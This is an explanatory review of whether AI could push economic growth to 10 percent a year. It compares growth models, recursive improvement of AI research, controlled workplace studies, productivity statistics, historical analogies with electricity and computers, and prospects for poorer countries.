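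So far AI has added to demand. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. The effect is small because the US imports most of the equipment. Including the effect of higher share prices, the estimated increase in GDP is about 0.6 percent, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower. Much of this effect would reverse if share prices fell. AI had not yet displaced many workers in the period studied, so the estimates provide little evidence about demand in the extreme scenario.

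Direct losses from cyberattacks would have to be extraordinarily large to prevent fast growth. If an economy growing 10 percent a year permanently lost 5 percent of its output to attacks over a decade, its growth would still average 9.4 percent a year. Defenders can also use AI. The greater danger is that a major attack would make firms and governments reluctant to give AI access to important systems, which would slow automation.

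Growth could probably reach 10 percent without explosive progress in technology. The worked example includes no new inventions, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production is enough. In the extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent although research adds almost nothing. Moll and Imas's claim that all five assumptions must hold is therefore too strong for a brief period of 10 percent growth, though it is more convincing for growth that lasts for decades. Even a brief period would require AI itself to improve quickly.

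### Would the growth come from research?

In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI's contribution to research, which many AI leaders expect to be its most important, adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas that year is just 0.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. The extra research would eventually raise it by about 10 percent, but most of that increase would take decades.

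*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches almost the opposite result, although Korinek co-wrote both papers. Its model has two feedback loops. Advances in one research field speed up others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

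A simplified version of the software loop shows why results can differ so much. Suppose AI does twice as much research per year every time its software becomes twice as good. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes 75 percent as long (1.5 / 2). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. The total time approaches 48 months as doublings continue, but never exceeds it. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

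Infinite progress is impossible, so the calculation shows only that progress would accelerate until something else limited it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists people, computing power and data as possible limits, and notes that a richer economy could pay for more computing power and data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that software progress may slow because researchers need computing power for experiments.

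The two models differ mainly in whether research leads to more automation. Korinek and colleagues set AI's future abilities in advance in the three scenarios, so research doesn't add to automation. Davidson and colleagues include this feedback and find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Their result is best read as showing that such growth is possible under strong assumptions, since no AI company has yet automated all software research.

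Large numbers of AI systems doing research may not be enough to start the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes how much research AI produces per unit of computing from the share of research tasks it can do. Models of the loop that ignore this difference imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That is implausible, so AI would have to master the hardest parts of research, not just do more of the easier parts.

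### The case for ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will raise growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs. They estimate that private research added 0.2 percentage points a year to US TFP growth between 1988 and 2022, and that public research added about as much. Labour productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year, with research accounting for about 20 percent of that growth and extra capital for about half. The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research workers, so AI has far more ordinary work to take over.

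The 20 percent figure probably understates what research contributes, because better technology also leads firms to buy more machines, and the calculation attributes that part of growth to capital. Counting it as an effect of research raises research's share to about 35 percent (0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 points out of 1.9). That is still a minority, although public research may also have benefits that take longer to appear.

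Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI can automate research first. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one does. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or planning long studies. AI that can do all of this could also do most other jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect widespread automation to come before research runs without people.

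This argument is weaker for AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* argues that companies have strong reasons to automate it early. AI researchers earn high salaries, few regulations cover their work, and AI companies understand it better than any other job. Errors also matter less in research than in a job like surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

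Erdil and Barnett accept that AI might speed up its own development, but think shortages of computing power would probably stop the process. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If it were the same between research effort and experiments in AI, software improvements would run out before AI became ten times as efficient. At an elasticity of one or more, the process could continue. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the elasticity in AI research, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

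Even if AI transformed research, reaching 10 percent growth through new ideas alone would be very difficult. If capital kept pace and the workforce grew slowly, total factor productivity would have to grow by about 5.8 percent a year instead of 1 percent. Ten years at that rate would equal about 58 years of ordinary progress. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, this would take about 30 times the normal research effort, including experiments, in every field. The new technologies would also have to spread through the economy within the same ten years.

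### The abilities each route requires

If growth comes from ordinary work, AI has to do common jobs such as accounting, customer service and programming with few mistakes, at low cost and with little supervision. It doesn't have to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners. In late 2026 the best models could do many of the tasks in these jobs, but not to the standard of a professional employee. Improving reliability would therefore probably raise growth more than improving scores in advanced mathematics. Firms would also have to let AI finish the work on its own, because the gains are far smaller when it only assists people.

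If growth comes from research in general, AI needs good judgement about which problems to study, the ability to work alone for weeks and a way to run experiments. These are among the weakest areas of today's systems.

Automating AI research first would require expertise in fewer fields and, initially, no physical skill. AI would have to do every part of software research, including choosing what to try next, and keep improving without a matching increase in computing power. The resulting AI would still have to do jobs outside AI research before GDP grew by 10 percent a year.

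Cheap, capable robots would matter later, once physical work became the main bottleneck. They would remove much of that bottleneck and could also build more data centres, power stations and robots.

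## Has AI raised productivity yet, and how long did earlier technologies take?

By late 2026 AI was clearly adding to US investment, but its effect on productivity was still too small to see in national figures. Large gains from electricity took about 40 years to reach factories, so the figures for AI are consistent with either a large gain that comes late or a gain that stays small.

### Investment, adoption and jobs so far

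In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reviewed the evidence available in about June 2026. They found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply and that consumers and firms were quickly taking up AI, though most firms still used it lightly or not at all. Demand from data centres had driven up the prices of memory chips and other parts. Software prices had risen too, and together these increases were large enough to add to overall inflation.

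Carollo and colleagues think AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think most of that change began before generative AI spread. However, they expect AI's effects to become large and long-lasting.

The effects on jobs also seem small and mixed, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve analysis, cites early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, however, calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

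The latest official figures for output per hour come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026):

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Output per hour grew at close to its long-run average rate over the full year. In the third quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, but growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter.

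AI has probably added less to productivity than the errors in these statistics. Korinek and colleagues' inputs for mid-2026 imply that AI has added about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The bureau's preliminary figure for the latest year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the revised one.

Comparing industries could reveal an effect that national totals hide, but the results are weak so far. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found signs that AI raises productivity, but the result was less robust in an alternative version of the model. Soto and colleagues found that output per hour grows faster in industries with more exposure to AI, such as finance and information. But the trends in industries with high, medium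 and low exposure have been fairly consistent over time, so AI probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Growth from building AI

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1 percent over the three months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4 percent. Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and business investment, including AI data centres and software (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). In the first estimate, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026).

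Much of that investment adds nothing to US output, because GDP counts only domestic production. If a company imports a server for $10,000, statisticians add $10,000 to investment and subtract $10,000 for imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that, in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, most of which is domestic.

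Furman reports that spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. That was 1.3 percent of GDP above the earlier trend, but about 1 point of the extra spending went on imports. This is the main reason he estimates that the boom raised GDP by only 0.3 percent.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, gives a much higher estimate of about 1.3 percentage points added to recent growth by AI-related investment (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). If that figure counts all the spending and three quarters of the equipment is imported, subtracting the imports leaves only about 0.3 points.

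Building also raises growth only while spending keeps increasing. If companies spent the same amount every year, GDP would stay higher but growth would return to its old rate. Furman estimates that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year if the boom ended and AI companies' share prices lost their gains. The economists surveyed in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, although their most common answer for when it would start was 2029 or later. For growth to last, firms have to get more output from using AI.

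### Controlled studies of AI at work

Experiments show that AI can save workers a lot of time on suitable tasks. In one of the largest, Cui and colleagues randomly gave an AI coding assistant to some of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those who used it completed 26 percent more tasks a week. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent. The assistant mainly suggested the next lines of code, far less than the agents of late 2026 can do.

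METR got the opposite result in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks, and the developers took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent. Workers' estimates of the time AI saves them can therefore be badly wrong.

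When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the developers who returned took about 18 percent less time with AI. The 95 percent interval ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the real saving was probably larger.

A third experiment tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant in ordinary office work for six months. Researchers randomly chose which of more than 7,000 employees at 66 large firms received it. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of their other work. It isn't clear whether the time saved raised the firms' output.

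Gains from AI also vary widely between people. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with an AI model or traditional materials. AI improved performance on average, but people who were poor at questioning and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. Giving participants maps of the main concepts narrowed the gap, which suggests firms can increase their gains by standardising how staff use AI.

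Companies report gains of similar size. Goldman Sachs found typical gains of about 30 percent in customer support and software development, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity in the whole economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Firms choose which results to publish, so the average firm's gain is probably below 30 percent.

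### Why gains on single tasks can disappear

A large saving on one task can shrink to almost nothing for a whole firm. The figures in this example are invented, but each step is realistic:

| Step | Gain that remains |
|---|---|
| AI cuts the time programmers spend writing code by 40% | 40% of coding time |
| Writing code is 30% of their job | 12% of programmers' time |
| Checking the AI's code takes up a quarter of the saving | 9% |
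| Half of the programmers use AI regularly | 4.5% |
| Programmers do a tenth of the firm's work | 0.45% of the firm's work |
| Half of the saved time goes into useful extra work | 0.23% |

Even the last gain is lost if another step, such as testing, limits output. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) warned that quality can also stagnate or fall when workers rely too much on AI or use it for tasks beyond its abilities.

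Danish data support this explanation. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average, but neither earnings nor hours had changed noticeably by 2024. The study predates capable agents, but it shows how chatbots can be widely used while earnings and hours stay almost the same.

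Some real gains may be missing from the statistics. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so a fall in price can look like a fall in output.

### Electric motors and computers

Electricity is the best-known case of a long delay. In 1899, 17 years after the first commercial power station opened, electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached about 25 percent in 1909, 55 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1929.

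At first, most factories replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts and belts. Machines had to stay close to the shafts, often on several floors of a narrow building. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order the work was done. This often required a new building, and owners were reluctant to abandon old ones that still worked.

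Manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1 percent a year in the first two decades of the twentieth century, then by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David linked about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors. Productivity growth rose less in the economy as a whole because most people worked outside factories.

Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by almost 3 percent until about 2004, when growth fell back to its earlier rate. Part of the speedup came from making computers, and part from industries that used them well, such as retailing.

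The computer boom added about 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth for roughly a decade, which made output per hour about 15 percent higher than it would have been. That annual gain is close to Goldman Sachs' forecast for AI and far below Amodei's 10 to 15 percent a year.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call their explanation for these delays the productivity J-curve. The retraining and reorganisation that a new technology requires create something valuable, but statisticians mostly count their cost and not their value. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, like the letter J.

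Take a firm with 100 workers who each produce one unit a year:

| Stage | Workers reorganising | Units sold | Measured productivity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 100 | |
| Reorganisation | 5 | 95 | −5% |
| Afterwards | 0 | 110 | +10% |

For a whole economy, the relationship is roughly:

measured growth = true growth − yearly rise in the share of work spent on reorganisation

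If that share rises from zero to 2 percent over four years, measured growth is half a percentage point too low each year. Measured growth is accurate once the share stops rising, and too high when the share falls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investments tied to computers and software would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent.

The J-curve can easily hide a small productivity gain from AI, but not a very large one. If AI had raised productivity by 3 percent by mid-2026 and only 0.3 percent showed up in the statistics, firms would have to be spending the other 2.7 percent of US output, about $900 billion a year, on reorganisation that the statistics don't count. That is more than the country spends on data centres, and it is hard to reconcile with surveys showing that most firms barely use AI.

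The theory also assumes that the reorganisation works. If a firm abandons an AI project after two years of work, the low productivity figures were accurate.

### Does AI spread faster because it is software?

Forecasters who expect fast growth argue that AI won't face these delays, because people can use it on computers they already own and it can help install itself.

AI has spread faster in its first years than some earlier technologies did. According to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026), nearly 40 percent of US adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. AI also took about three years to reach 5 percent of work tasks, while electric motors took 17 years to reach 5 percent of factory power.

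But AI's share of tasks has since been rising by about two percentage points a year, the same rate at which electric motors' share of factory power rose between 1899 and 1909. The two measures aren't equivalent, and AI's share could rise faster as agents improve. So far, though, AI's advantage as software has mainly been that people try it quickly.

AI can help with the technical part of reorganisation, such as writing the code that connects it to a firm's databases. It is less help when managers have to decide who is responsible for mistakes, persuade staff to change how they work or get a regulator's approval. If a firm needs four years of technical work and six years of other changes, making the technical work instant shortens the reorganisation from ten years to six. New firms can avoid much of this by building their business around AI from the start, although they still need time to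 win customers from older firms.

AI also depends on hardware, including the chips in data centres. Carollo and colleagues report higher memory prices, which are a sign that supply can't keep up with demand.

The historical record can't show whether an AI productivity boom will arrive by 2035, because it is unclear whether delays are getting shorter. Electricity took about 40 years from the first power station to the boom of the 1920s. Computers took 24 years from the microprocessor of 1971 to the boom of 1995, and if the delay shrank by the same proportion again, AI's boom would begin about 15 years after ChatGPT, in 2037. But the delay for computers was 44 years, no shorter than electricity's, if it is counted from the first commercial US computer in 1951.

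### The fastest growth on record

Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, as Davidson notes. Much faster growth has happened, but in special conditions:

| Case | Average growth per year | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1941–1943 | 18% | War production, using idle workers and factories |
| Japan, 1955–1973 | About 9% | Investment and technology from abroad |
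| China, 1978–2010 | About 10% | Investment, exports and technology from abroad |
| Guyana, 2020–2024 | About 40% | Newly discovered oil |

The US case shows that a large, advanced economy can grow by more than 15 percent a year for a short time. The US had many unemployed workers available, and the government bought the output. AI workers could provide a similar supply of extra labor, but they could not replace the government as the buyer.

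Japan and China sustained fast growth for decades because they could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. A country at the technological frontier has nobody to copy, so to grow as fast it would need AI to supply new methods as well as labour. Sustained growth that fast has no precedent at the frontier, but that doesn't rule it out, since no country had sustained even 2 percent growth per person before the 19th century.

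### What poorer countries would need

Poorer countries do have technology to copy, and Amodei hopes AI could help them copy it much faster. In his "dream scenario", their economies grow 20 percent a year. Ten percentage points come from better economic decisions made with AI advice, and ten from the spread of technologies that AI helped develop, including medicines.

Amodei bases the first part of the scenario on East Asia, where planners promoted exports and made a few other important choices well. He suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or exceed that success. But the scenario requires the whole developing world to grow twice as fast as China did in its best decades. Amodei presents it as a goal, not the default outcome, and is less confident about growth than about inventions.

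Good advice helps only if a government is willing and able to follow it. Amodei names corruption and weak institutions as obstacles, and expects some governments to be sceptical of AI advisers. Leaders often know which policies would help their country but keep worse ones that benefit their supporters.

Investment is another limit, as it is for growth from full automation. If a country's capital is worth three years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, growing 10 percent a year requires investing 45 percent of output, close to China's peak share. Growing 20 percent a year requires 75 percent, which would leave very poor people only a quarter of their output to live on. Foreign investors would have to supply much of the money, or AI would have to make each machine and building far more productive. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa also lack electricity.

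Amodei points out that mobile phones spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities, and AI can reach people through the same phones. However, output per person in the region was no higher in 2024 than in 2014. Phones improved life in many ways, but they couldn't replace roads, power stations or stable government. AI could also stop poor countries from growing the way East Asia did, if robots make cheap factory labour less valuable. Amodei accepts that automation is a problem for countries that haven't yet industrialised.

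Early trials have had mixed results. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave an AI business adviser to randomly chosen small business owners in Kenya. It had no effect on average. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, but those who were struggling did about 8 percent worse. In Nigeria, a World Bank trial of after-school lessons with an AI tutor raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations in six weeks, a large effect for such a short programme.

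Health may improve sooner than incomes. Amodei is most optimistic about distributing treatments, because campaigns have eradicated smallpox. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to deliver than repeated treatment. It would also help the economy, since healthier people can work and study more.

### What users gain outside GDP

Free chatbots may already benefit people about as much as AI investment has raised GDP. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want in exchange for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. With about 82 million US users in 2024, the yearly value is:

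82 million × $98 × 12 = about $96 billion

That is roughly 0.3 percent of US GDP that year, and far more than users paid. The tools have since improved and gained users, so the value is probably higher now.

The figure is rough, partly because people usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Some also use AI for work, so part of the value already appears in GDP. The estimate doesn't subtract harms such as bad advice, and it can't include benefits that don't exist yet, such as new medicines.

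### Telling a late gain from a small one

National productivity figures will take years to settle the question, because they vary so much. Suppose growth in output per hour typically differs from its trend by 1.2 percentage points in any one year. The number of years needed to detect a change is roughly:

years = (2 × 1.2 / change in growth)²

A rise of two percentage points in annual productivity growth would stand out within about two years, and a one-point rise within six. A half-point rise would take 23 years to stand out, and Acemoglu's 0.1-point rise would take more than 500. The formula assumes that economists know how fast productivity would have grown without AI, so it would really take longer.

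More detailed data could give an answer sooner. Soto and colleagues recommend watching whether productivity in highly exposed industries pulls away from the rest. Other comparisons would help too:

| Data | Signs of a late gain | Signs of a small gain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | Keeps rising, including at small firms | Levels off |
| Firms that adopted AI early | Pull further ahead of similar firms each year | Keep a small, steady lead |
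| Spending on retraining and redesigning jobs | High now, then falling as output rises | Low, or high with no later rise in output |
| Productivity in exposed industries | Speeds up compared with other industries and with its own past | Follows its old trend |
| Prices of services that use AI heavily | Fall compared with other prices | Follow other prices |

The most useful comparison is probably between early and late adopters, because the J-curve implies that early adopters should look worse at first and better a few years later. Firms that adopt early are often better managed to begin with, so researchers would also have to compare each firm with its own past.

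Much of this information doesn't exist yet. Goldschlag (2026) argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that researchers need accurate, detailed answers to basic questions, such as how many firms and workers use AI and what they use it for. US national accounts have no separate entry for AI and don't count most spending on reorganisation as investment. A survey that followed the same firms for several years and recorded their AI use, retraining costs and output would fill the largest gap.
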